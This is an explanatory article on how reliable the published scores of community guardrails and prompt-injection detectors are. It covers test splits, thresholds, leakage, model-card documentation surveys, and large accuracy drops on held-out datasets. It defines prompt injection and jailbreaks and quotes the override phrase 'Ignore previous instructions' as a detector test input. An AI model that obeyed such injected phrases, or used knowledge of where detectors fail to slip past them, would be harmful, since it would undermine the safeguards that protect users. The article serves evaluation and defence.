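# How trustworthy are self-reported metrics for community-published AI safety tools?

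## What are community-published safety tools, and what do their scores measure?

Community-published AI safety tools are models and filters that anyone can download and attach to an AI system to block harmful text in its inputs or outputs. Hobbyists, start-ups, universities and large companies make these tools and upload them to a model hub, a public site for sharing trained models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models during 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

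Publishers usually describe a model in a model card, a text file that appears on the model's page. Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards* asks them to cover the intended uses, training data and evaluation results. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* makes the developer, the person who wrote the code and ran the training, responsible for the results. Such scores are self-reported metrics, meaning that the tool's publisher alone produced them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a comparison of fifteen published tools, describes teams choosing between tools by their benchmark scores.

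Most of the tools are guardrails or detectors. A guardrail is a separate model or filter that checks the input or output of an AI system and flags or blocks unsafe content. A detector is a classifier that flags one kind of content, such as toxic text, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse) or prompt injections (text that tries to override an AI system's existing instructions). A user can type an injection directly, or an attacker can plant one in an email or web page that an AI agent later reads for the user.

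Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes two common designs for these tools. Some are small language models that can only classify text, not generate it. Others are generative models, the kind behind chatbots, that a publisher has prompted or trained to act as a judge.

### Who publishes them

The resources behind these tools vary widely. Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), released Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrails that classify both the user's prompt and the model's response. A table of guardrails in *TRACE* (2026) lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard, all in-house, and also includes Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Start-ups and universities sometimes publish together. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) has one author at the company of that name and one at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

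Other tools come from people working alone. *Prompt Injection Guard*, by alvi42, is a detector from a 35-day portfolio project aimed at getting a job at the AI company Anthropic. It took about 28 minutes to train on a graphics card provided through Google's Colab service. *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, by astoreyai, reports that training took 56 seconds on an ordinary processor.

On the hub, a model from any of these publishers gets the same kind of page, with the same space for a score. Hugging Face reports that models from independent or unaffiliated developers made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. These figures cover all models, not just safety tools.

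### From a dataset to a download

*How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, from the software company deepset, describes an early detector that was built and published in the usual way. The company collected 662 prompts, of which 263 were injections and 399 were legitimate questions and keyword searches. It added prompts that combined a legitimate request with an injection, as well as translations, because switching languages could get an injection past the detector. It then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrow task. The resulting model was 99.1% accurate on prompts that deepset had set aside for testing. The company uploaded the model and dataset to Hugging Face and suggested using the model as a filter in front of a question-answering system.

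deepset's 99.1% accuracy appears to come from a test of only 116 prompts. astoreyai, who later trained on the same dataset, lists 546 prompts for training and 116 for testing. One error in 116 gives 99.1%, and deepset mentions a single failure. With so few test prompts, the true accuracy could by chance be about 95%, even on new prompts of the same kind.

The last step is the download. Mozilla.ai's software loads a guardrail in a few lines of code, and its announcement uses deepset's detector as the example. A company could copy those lines into its customer-support assistant, read "99.1%" and never test the filter on its own customers' messages. How often this happens is unclear. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about Hugging Face models in general. One praised the models as "plug and play", but practitioners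 usually downloaded a few candidates, adapted them, tested them and compared the results. Experience may explain this habit, since nine of the 12 had seen models' actual performance differ from what was claimed.

### Splits, class balance and the threshold

Before training, a careful publisher divides the data into three splits: a training split for fitting the model, a validation split for choosing among versions of it (for instance, by deciding when to stop training), and a test split for measuring the final version, ideally once. alvi42 divided 11,690 examples 70/15/15, which left 1,754 for the test.

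The validation split needs to be separate from the test split because publishers use validation scores to choose between versions of a model. If a publisher trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that version is probably good but also somewhat lucky on those examples, so its validation score runs high. Only held-out data, which is used for neither training nor choosing, avoids this bias. The model described in the card for *Prompt Injection Guardrail* got all 53 prompts in a hand-written set right, but the card directs readers to a lower result, 58 of 60 attacks caught, because only those 60 never influenced training or model selection.

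Class balance is the share of examples in each class, here mostly attack and benign. About 40% of deepset's prompts are attacks. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* describes a much larger public collection of 262,000 training rows, half attacks and half benign. In live traffic, however, Liu points out that a detector screening everything an agent reads will process benign text far more often than injections.

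A detector typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of model. Liu ran PIGuard, a detector from 2025, on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, travel and banking. At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injected texts but also flagged 20.0% of the benign ones. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of benign texts, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. The best threshold can also be far from 0.5. On the validation split of *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, the best thresholds for two published detectors were 0.002 and 0.986. *PIDS-Bench* treats such extreme values as a sign that the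 detectors' scores do not fit the data at all, rather than as settings to use.

### What the metrics count

Once the threshold is fixed, each text in a test set is either a caught attack, a missed attack, a false alarm, or a harmless text correctly passed. In a made-up test of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them attacks, the detector catches 180 attacks and raises 40 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
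|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics are different fractions of these counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of attacks that the detector flags | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Precision | share of flagged prompts that are attacks | 180 / 220 | 82% |
| False positive rate | share of benign prompts that the detector flags | 40 / 800 | 5% |
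| Accuracy | share of all prompts that the detector judges correctly | (180 + 760) / 1,000 | 94% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90) | 0.86 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it will not have a high F1 unless most of the test set consists of attacks.

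Recall and false positive rate each come from a single row of the first table, so adding more benign prompts of the same kind would not change either. Precision, accuracy and F1 combine the rows and therefore depend on the class balance. For example, the same detector has lower precision where attacks are rarer.

Accuracy is the easiest score to misread. A detector that flags nothing would score 80% on this test by getting the 800 benign prompts right, while catching no attacks. Such detectors exist on the hub. The card for sahilchat's *m1_promptguard_deberta* lists recall 0, false positive rate 0 and accuracy 0.5, which is only possible if the model passes everything and half the test set is attacks. With a larger share of benign prompts in the test set, the same model would have shown a respectable accuracy. Its reported loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, is "nan" ("not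 a number"), so the training probably failed.

AUC, short for area under the curve, can't be calculated from the four boxes alone. It is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign prompt, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The made-up test contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. In 180 × 760 = 136,800 of them, the attack scores above the threshold and the benign prompt below it, which is the right order. In 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, the order is wrong. The counts don't determine the order of the remaining pairs, so the AUC could be anything from 0.855 to 0.995.

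AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it also includes performance at thresholds that nobody could use. On AgentDojo, PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83 but caught only 2.1% of injections at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A score can be wrong because the publisher mistyped it, computed it with faulty code or left an old version's result in place. Sometimes the model card contains enough information to reveal a problem. For example, the accuracy stated for thirtyninetythree's *DeBERTa Prompt Injection Guard* does not fit the stated precision, recall and class balance, so either a figure is wrong or the test data were not as described.

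A score can also be correct but measured on unsuitable data, as seems to be the case with deepset's 99.1%. Liu tried the same detector on thousands of words of ordinary prose and markup from READMEs, the files that introduce software projects. It flagged every benign passage, and more than three quarters of the harmless texts that AgentDojo's tools return to an agent. Liu dropped it from the comparison as unusable. These results don't make the 99.1% false, because that figure describes short questions and keyword searches set against injections. The problem is distribution shift, a difference in kind between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Mozilla.ai lists this among the reasons companies complain that guardrails fail in their own setting. It also lists mismatched categories, since a guardrail can apply its own definition of "unsafe" perfectly and still be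 wrong for a company that defines the term differently.

A score can also be correct but described in too little detail to interpret. The card for *DeBERTa v3 Prompt Injection Detector* reports a "final" accuracy of 0.9959, with 52,903 training samples and 5,879 validation samples, but gives no count for a test split. Readers cannot tell from these figures whether the publisher measured accuracy on an untouched test set or on the same validation samples used to pick the final version, which would inflate the score. Hugging Face's tutorial *Building a model card* recommends naming the metric, dataset, split and decision threshold, which would answer the question, but the hub does not require a card, and missing documentation is common.

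None of the three requires dishonesty. Setting aside a random part of one's own data for testing is standard practice, and deepset warned in its guide that the model fits only the type of legitimate prompts deepset had chosen. Some publishers even advise against relying on their best number. The card for orel12's *edge-guard*, a small detector for phones and similar devices, leads with 99.5% of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate on a random split, then reports 61.7% on a dataset left entirely out of training. orel12 tells readers to go by the lower figure, explaining that the public jailbreak collections overlap heavily, and adds that the detector wrongly flags 35.1% of harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" or "pretend". A comparison chart that listed only the 99.5% would be accurate but would omit these weaker results.

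## What do model cards disclose about how a score was obtained?

orel12's two figures, 99.5% and 61.7%, are useful together because orel12 explains what data each one came from. To read any detector's score this way, a user needs to know which split the publisher tested on, how many examples it contained and how many of them were attacks. The threshold matters too, and so does whether the publisher removed test prompts that also appeared in the training data.

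The model card template proposed in 2019 has nine sections, including one for the metrics and how developers calculated them, and one for the test data and why they chose it. Hugging Face adopted the term and shows each model's README under the label "Model Card", but it does not check what the file contains, as *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) points out. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the 2019 template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. That gap matters less for a detector, because its purpose is to catch attacks and the ordinary evaluation section covers how well it does so.

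### Cards in 2022

Bhat and colleagues examined how closely practice had followed the proposal. They collected 132 documents: 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 cards from companies, and 30 GitHub READMEs that did not mention model cards. They first tried to rate how well each document covered a topic, but the raters disagreed too often, so they instead used 22 yes/no questions about whether a piece of information was present.

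Only four items appeared in more than half of the documents: the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it handles. Each of the six items about evaluation appeared in fewer than half, including the simplest one, whether the document reported any evaluation statistics. The Hugging Face cards reported statistics at least as often as the other documents, but less often explained them or described the test data.

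The raters generally ignored linked papers, which lowers these counts. Of the 132 documents, 45 pointed to an academic paper without summarizing it. Users might find the missing test set in the paper, but a model card is meant to give them that information directly.

Documentation was worse in a random sample of cards. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) drew 378 cards from the 21,902 non-empty ones on the hub in July 2022. Two of the researchers sorted every section into the categories of the model card standard, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Only 6.9% of the cards had a section on metrics, while 57.7% had one on training data. In 30.2% of the cards, the training-data heading had nothing under it.

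In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed all 32,111 model cards on the hub in October 2022, which belonged to 43% of the models there. Their program searched for keywords that mark each section, and found an evaluation section in 15.4% of cards and a training section in 74.3%.

Many of those evaluation sections contained no score. Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences by topic and found results such as F1 in 26.9% of the sections and descriptions of the test data in 37.8%. By this count, only about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section with results, although automatic topic grouping probably misses some.

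The opposite problem, a score without a description, can arise when training software generates the card automatically at the end of a run. A typical card of this kind gives accuracy, precision and recall on "the evaluation set", with "More information needed" where the description of the data should be.

### More recent counts

Newer work finds scores in far more cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and coded each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards included evaluation metrics. About 65% included something on safety evaluation, though often only in general terms. The paper says the sample covers diverse model types and sizes but does not call it random.

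In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on January 11, 2026. Using a keyword search, they counted safety-specific fields for 376 of the 500 models (75.2%), but a keyword match is weak evidence that anyone tested the model. They report that safety sections often consist of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and don't explain how the model was evaluated or under what attacks its safety broke down.

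Two other recent studies examined the metadata, a structured block at the top of a card that software can process. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covered all 1,922,385 models on the hub in August 2025 and found that only 136,890 (7.1%) declared a training dataset in their metadata. This affects test scores because nobody can check whether a test was new to a model without knowing what the model was trained on.

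Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a software-security organization, to turn each model's page into a machine-readable inventory. A dataset appeared in 39.35% of the inventories and technical limitations in 16.74%, but the metrics field was empty in all of them.

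### Why the surveys disagree

Depending on the survey, then, evaluation metrics appear in more than 90% of cards, in 6.9% or in none.

| Survey | Sample | What the researchers looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, 50 from Hugging Face | any evaluation statistics, read by hand | under 50% |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, 2022 | a metrics section, read by hand | 6.9% |
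| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | keywords for an evaluation section | 15.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, 2025 | evaluation metrics anywhere in the card | over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | a metric field in a generated inventory | 0% |

Sampling explains much of the spread. Most models on the hub are obscure, and a random sample includes many that nobody expected others to use. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, for example, discuss a model that imitates the tweets of former US vice president Mike Pence. In Liang and colleagues' data, 47% of the 100 most-downloaded models had an evaluation section, three times the overall share.

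The figures for training datasets follow the same pattern. Jewitt and colleagues found a declared dataset for 7.1% of all models. Among models with at least one "like" and the models these were built from, they could link 26% to a known dataset, sometimes through an ancestor. Erfan and colleagues' 39.35% comes from models with more than 100 downloads. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of 159,000 models that found 14%.

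But popularity can't explain the whole gap between 47% and more than 90%. The rest probably comes from what each team counted. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation sections under 52 different names, so a program that searches for a few keywords will miss some. A strict reading of the standard's categories can miss some too, since results under a heading such as "Performance" might not count as a metrics section. Mamirov and colleagues looked for the topic wherever it appeared in the card.

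Reporting habits may also have improved between 2022 and 2025. No survey has applied one method to both years, so the size of any improvement is unknown. In Liang and colleagues' data, the share of cards with an evaluation section was falling.

The 0% almost certainly arose because the extraction tool could not retrieve scores. Ten other fields also came out at exactly zero across all 97,940 models, including intended use, which Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found as a heading in about half of the cards they examined. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may influence which fields appear. The hub has a place for machine-readable results, and some publishers use it. Behring (2026) entered six scores there for *prompt-injection-lora*, and the site labels each one "self-reported". Anyone who wants to compare scores at scale probably still has to read prose.

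The 90% figure is probably more relevant to a reader choosing a well-known model today, since the card will usually include some score. But a card with nothing but "F1: 0.99" could pass as one that includes evaluation metrics, and none of these surveys counted how many cards give the size of the test set, its class balance or the threshold.

### Six detector cards

No survey seems to have looked specifically at the model cards of guardrails or detectors. The closest is a breakdown by task in Erfan and colleagues' paper. Of the 1,266 text-classification models in their sample, 720 (57%) had a declared dataset. Most small detectors belong to this category, but so do sentiment classifiers, topic classifiers and many other models.

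The six model cards below are examples of what publishers of safety tools write down and what they leave out. They are a convenience sample and all describe prompt-injection detectors, so percentages drawn from them would be meaningless. The hub shows monthly downloads for three of them, each between 18 and 25, so cards for heavily used tools may look different.

Two come from sources discussed earlier, alvi42's portfolio project and the card for *Prompt Injection Guardrail*. Ahmed and Sinthia's *Prompt Injection Detector (mBERT fine-tuned)* describes a university course project. A4Ash's *Prompt Injection Classifier (DistilBERT)* and Bhutto's *DistilBERT Prompt-Injection Detector* are fine-tuned versions of the same compact language model. Behring's detector is part of a research project on evaluation methods, and Behring does not recommend using it in practice.

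| Card | Test data | Test size | Attack / benign | Duplicates removed | Threshold | Test on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Sinthia | held-out test split | 567 | 291 / 276 | yes | more probable class wins (usage code) | none |
| A4Ash | test set of original prompts | 1,380 | 798 / 582 | yes | not stated | mentioned, no figures |
| alvi42 | held-out test split | 1,754 | not stated | yes | not stated | none |
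| *Prompt Injection Guardrail* | test split | 2,112 | "class-balanced", no counts | yes | 0.5 (usage code) | sets of 53 and 60 prompts |
| Bhutto | deepset's test split | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 52 attacks, no benign prompts |
| Behring | named outside datasets | not stated | not stated | not stated | set for 1% false positives | yes, all the card's scores |

Class counts take up little space and help readers calculate error rates that a model card omits. A4Ash does not report a false positive rate, but readers can work it out. The detector caught 790 of 798 attacks. Its precision of 0.986 implies that it flagged 801 prompts in total, so it wrongly flagged 11 of the 582 benign prompts, or 1.9%. Ahmed and Sinthia list precision and recall for each class. Their benign recall of 0.8768 means that the detector flagged 34 of 276 harmless prompts, about one in eight.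 This many false positives would annoy users in most applications, but the overall accuracy of 88% does not reveal the problem.

alvi42's card has a breakdown too, but by type of attack, and 1,566 of the 1,754 test prompts fall under "unknown". The table of types therefore can't tell a reader how many prompts were benign.

Bhutto's model card gives neither the size of deepset's test split nor the counts behind its scores on it, but this matters less because the split is public and anyone can download the prompts and check. astoreyai lists 116 prompts in the split, so Bhutto's accuracy of 0.9052 means 105 were classified correctly. The precision of 1.0 means all 11 errors were missed attacks, and the recall of 0.8167 fits 49 attacks caught out of 60. The card also reports 51 of 52 attack prompts caught on another set. That result is harder to use because the set contains no benign text, so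 a detector that flagged everything would have scored 52.

Raw test output in a model card sometimes discloses more than a tidy summary. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M vi*, by MinhNghia, includes the raw test log, with sixteen-digit decimals and processing speed. The test ran at 64.065 samples per second for 20.9474 seconds, so it had 1,342 examples. The unrounded scores then fit only one plausible set of counts, in which the model missed eight of 643 attacks and raised one false alarm. Readers could not have worked out these counts from scores rounded to "99%".

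#### Duplicates and thresholds

Four of the six publishers say they removed duplicates, which can mean deleting only identical prompts or also removing near copies. Identical prompts are easy to delete, but public attack collections also contain many near copies that differ by a word or two. alvi42 used MinHash, which can catch near copies by estimating how much of their wording two texts share. The card for *Prompt Injection Guardrail* reports the near-duplicate overlap that remained between training and test data, 0.52%. Ahmed and Sinthia and A4Ash mention deduplication without describing the method.

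Every card in the table except Behring's omits the threshold or gives it only in sample code. Readers can often guess it, since 0.5 is the usual default and has the same effect as picking the more probable of two classes. For some detectors, the exact value hardly matters. According to the *Prompt Injection Guardrail* card, at most one of the 53 prompts in its hand-written set scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold within that range would change the classification of at most one of them.

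The guess can also be badly wrong. Euanyu, in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, gives a threshold of 0.9808 for a detector that screens retrieved documents, and explains that it keeps false positives at or below 2% on development data. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag documents much more readily. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) argue that published evaluations of such detectors often leave the threshold undisclosed or tune it separately for each dataset. Separate tuning makes the results look better than they would in deployment, where a filter usually has to use one threshold for all its traffic. Goehausen and Sousa were presenting a vendor's own benchmark, which gave them a reason to criticize earlier ones, but their objection is sound.

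#### What counts as an attack

The table has no column for what the labels mean, and a discussion on Hugging Face's forum shows why that matters. DeshwalX announced a small detector in *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, reporting an F1 of 1.00 for adversarial prompts on the test set of WildGuard, a public benchmark for moderation tools. The post gave no threshold or class counts. Another user assumed a threshold of 0.5 and got an F1 of 0.990 on a public English copy of the test set, close to the reported score.

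The same user then tried sentences that mention an attack without making one. The detector gave very high scores to a request to translate "Ignore previous instructions", and even to an ordinary instruction to ignore the previous draft of a document. Whether the translation request is a false alarm depends on how the publisher defines "adversarial", which could cover any text that contains an injection or only text that tries to override the system's instructions. The user recommended defining the term first, then reporting the counts behind each score and the recall at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

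#### Uncertainty and bad news

Some publishers disclose information that makes their tools look less impressive. A4Ash warns that its source datasets contain wrong labels, with benign prompts marked as injections and some harmful requests marked as benign. This limits how much a score of 0.99 can mean, because a detector is marked correct on a mislabeled prompt only if it repeats the labeling error.

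alvi42 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.992 to 0.998 around an F1 of 0.996 (the average over the two classes). The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set many times from its own examples and recording how much the score moves. It is good practice, and deepset's 116-prompt test would have benefited from it. But it measures only the luck of which prompts landed in the test set. It can't account for prompts of a kind that the test set lacks.

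Behring's results show how large that second kind of error can be. Behring's project page gives the detector an AUC of 0.993 on familiar types of attack. On the pooled outside datasets, the AUC is 0.383, with an interval of 0.374 to 0.393, which is worse than random scoring. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the detector caught essentially none of the outside attacks. Alvi42's interval and Behring's are both narrow, and nobody could have predicted a drop of 0.6 from either.

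Behring put the outside results on the model card. The card also includes commands that download the detector, repeat the evaluation on an ordinary processor in 10 to 30 minutes and check that the scores match to within 0.0001. Few readers will run these commands, but they remove most of the guesswork about splits and settings. The sizes and class counts missing from the table matter less when a reader can rerun the whole evaluation.

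#### Tests that nobody else can see

Companies sometimes describe a careful test without releasing it. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a copy of Meta's card for a small detector, reports the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, which is more useful than accuracy. The scores come from a private benchmark built from datasets separate from the training data. Protect AI, a security company, compared two versions of its own detector on more than 20,000 injections that it had excluded from training. Both designs sound better than a random split of the training data. Companies have decent reasons to keep such tests private, since a published test soon ends up in somebody's training set, but outsiders then can't check that the test data was kept separate from the training data.

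Training data can also be private. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, the user timesler asked Protect AI what data its detector was trained on. A representative replied that the company balances "transparency and confidentiality", and that the data combined public datasets with custom injections drawn from research and community feedback. The company's model card credits the datasets whose licenses require credit.

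Other publishers build on the model, and their users lack the same information. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a compressed copy of the Protect AI detector. HikmaAI refers readers to the original card for training details, so its users can't see whatever Protect AI keeps confidential.

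## Was the tool scored on data it had not seen?

If a detector was trained on some of its test prompts, its score partly measures memory. Machine-learning researchers call it leakage when information about the test reaches the model, or the people building it, before the test. Outsiders can't check whether the test prompts were in the training data if that data is private.

Scoring a detector on its own training prompts is an obvious leak, and so is scoring it on the validation prompts used to choose which version to release. Other leaks are easy to miss. A random split can put a prompt in the training data and a lightly reworded copy in the test data. Even without copies, the test data can come from the same few datasets as the training data. A public benchmark can also end up in the training data by accident.

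### Training and validation data

A program that stores every training prompt with its label will score 100% on those prompts and be useless on others. Large neural networks can memorize similarly, so a score on training data is almost no evidence of how well a detector will work in use. Few publishers would report a training score on purpose, but readers can't rule it out if the model card doesn't state which data split was used for scoring.

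Scoring on validation data is an easier mistake to make. Training usually runs for several epochs, or passes through the data. The publisher saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch and keeps the one with the best validation score. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 95%, and the validation split has 116 prompts. Luck typically moves each measured accuracy by about 2 points, so the best of ten independent results would be roughly 3 points too high. With 5,879 validation prompts, as in *DeBERTa v3 Prompt Injection Detector*, it would be less than half a point too high. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same errors, so the real excess is usually smaller.

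Choosing the threshold on the test data has a similar effect. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) compare their company's detector with competitors by resetting its threshold on each dataset to match the competitor's false positive rate. They then score the detector on the same prompts, which they acknowledge slightly inflates its results. For their headline score, they describe choosing the threshold on separate validation data in one passage, but searching for it over the same predictions that produce the score in another. With a single threshold and 12,111 prompts, the two methods would probably give nearly the same score.

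### What "the evaluation set" means

Some cards leave the split unclear because software generated them. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a program for training models, can also produce what its documentation calls "a draft of a model card". The author gives it a training dataset and an evaluation dataset (`eval_dataset`), which can be a validation split, a test split or even the training data.

The card generator's source code does not check whether the model had already seen the evaluation data. It prints a fixed sentence, "It achieves the following results on the evaluation set", followed by the scores from the last evaluation in the training log. The author has to fill in the description of the data below that. If the author loaded the data from a CSV or JSON file and gave it no name, the card describes the model as fine-tuned on "an unknown dataset".

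The code can record the name of the split in the card's metadata, but it drops the entry if the task, dataset or metric is missing. The results list in the metadata of *deberta-v3-base-injection* is empty. The card's source still contains a hidden comment to the author: "You should probably proofread and complete it".

The visible part of *deberta-v3-base-injection* reports an accuracy of 0.9914 on "the evaluation set" but doesn't describe the data. That accuracy fits 115 correct answers out of 116. The page also lists 69 training steps per epoch with eight prompts per step, which fits a training set of 546 prompts. Both sizes match deepset's dataset, so this is probably the detector that deepset described as 99.1% accurate on prompts set aside for testing.

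The same card lists the accuracy after each epoch, starting at 0.9741 (113 of 116), next to a column headed "Validation Loss". The same 116 prompts therefore appear to be the test data in deepset's guide, the evaluation set in the card's main text and the validation data in its table. The card doesn't show whether deepset used these scores to make any choices about the model, though with only three epochs the benefit would have been small.

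*Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, which describes the first version of Protect AI's detector, uses the same sentence about "the evaluation set". It reports an accuracy of 0.9999, or one error in 10,000 prompts, after training on "multiple combined datasets". Readers would want to know whether the detector was trained on those prompts or on others from the same sources.

The standard instructions make it easy to mix up validation and testing. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* evaluates the model after each epoch, saves only the best checkpoint and loads it when training ends. This is sensible if the author then tests the model on a third split, but the example runs without one. Either way, the drafted card will report results on the evaluation data. An older tutorial for the same library used a dataset's "test" split for validation.

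In a forum post, *Autogenerated model cards not showing the best metrics*, a user did the same, passing in the split named "test" and letting the F1 on it decide both when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Training stopped after ten epochs, with the best score in the seventh. The user was worried instead that the card showed the lower score from the tenth epoch, which left it unclear which checkpoint was on the hub. A second user, in *How to update the model card with the best model*, asked how to make the card match the checkpoint that the software had loaded. In such cases the card understates the score on the evaluation data because the code takes the last result instead of the best one.

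### Copies on both sides of a split

Even with a proper test split, near copies of test prompts can end up in the training data. Many evaluations use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats this until every part has been the test set. If the division is random and a prompt has one near copy, there is about an 80% chance that the copy is in the training data when the prompt is tested. With two near copies, the chance that at least one is there rises to 96%.

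A grouped split prevents this by keeping copies in the same part of the data. Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector with both a row-wise split, which assigned each prompt to a part separately, and a grouped split. For the grouped split, they first linked any two prompts that shared at least about 80% of the five-character sequences found in either one. If prompt A was linked to B and B to C, all three formed one group, and the whole group went into the same part.

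The difference in F1 between the two versions estimates how much the copies inflated the score. Goehausen and Sousa explain the calculation but do not report the result. Their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the row-wise split, which allows copies on both sides. Because they are evaluating their own company's product, this omission matters more than it would in an outside study.

They also present a random-label check as evidence against leakage. They shuffled the correct labels and compared them with the detector's existing predictions, which then did no better than chance. But any predictions would score at chance against shuffled labels, even those of a detector that had memorized the whole test, so the check can't reveal this kind of leak.

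Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that grouping also misses some related prompts. A thorough paraphrase, translation or encoded version of a prompt shares few character sequences with the original, so the method treats it as new. For example, deepset's dataset includes translated prompts, and a random split could have put an injection in the training data and its translation in the test data.

Removing copies may not be enough. In *Prompt-Injection Classification*, Behring (2026) trained several detectors on four public collections of direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the AI system openly. Behring found no exact or near matches between the splits, but at a threshold of 0.5, a fine-tuned language model caught 93.4% of attacks in the validation data and only 62.5% in collections left out of its training. Something other than copying probably explains most of that difference.

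### New prompts from familiar datasets

The most likely explanation is that each dataset has its own style. One dataset might consist entirely of benign business emails and another entirely of short harmful requests. A detector could classify both perfectly by recognizing which dataset a text came from, without learning anything about attacks. It would also score well on a random split, because the test set would contain emails and requests from the same two datasets.

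Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the reward:

1. Gather several datasets and record which one each prompt came from.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train a detector on the others, and use only those to choose the checkpoint and threshold.
4. Score the detector on the dataset that was set aside.
5. Start again with a different dataset set aside, until each has had its turn.

Holding out each of 17 datasets in turn means training 17 detectors. The detector that a publisher releases is usually an eighteenth, trained on all the datasets. The results therefore estimate how well the training method works on data from a new source, but they don't measure the released detector's performance.

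Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this method to measure how misleading ordinary splits are. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 public datasets and merged two similar ones for the test. The datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were simple classifiers that took as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

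With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test splits. On whole datasets held out of training, it was 0.912, 8.4 points below cross-validation. With three other language models, the gaps were 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time.

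| Dataset | Accuracy on its test split, other prompts from it in training | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron result would be a serious problem in practice. All of the Enron emails in the left-out test are benign, so an accuracy of 82.6% means the detector wrongly flagged more than one in six. Attack detection also depended heavily on the underlying language model. Two detectors looked excellent in cross-validation, but the one built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset called InjecAgent, while the one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

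Part of the AUC gap could come from how Fomin calculated AUC. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so Fomin could not calculate an AUC for each dataset and instead pooled scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. A score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The accuracy figures avoid this problem. Their two columns come from different samples of each dataset, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 16 to 25 points.

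#### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin also looked for direct evidence that the detectors were using the style of the datasets. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Prompts therefore contain information about their source that a detector could use, but this result alone doesn't show that the detectors use it.

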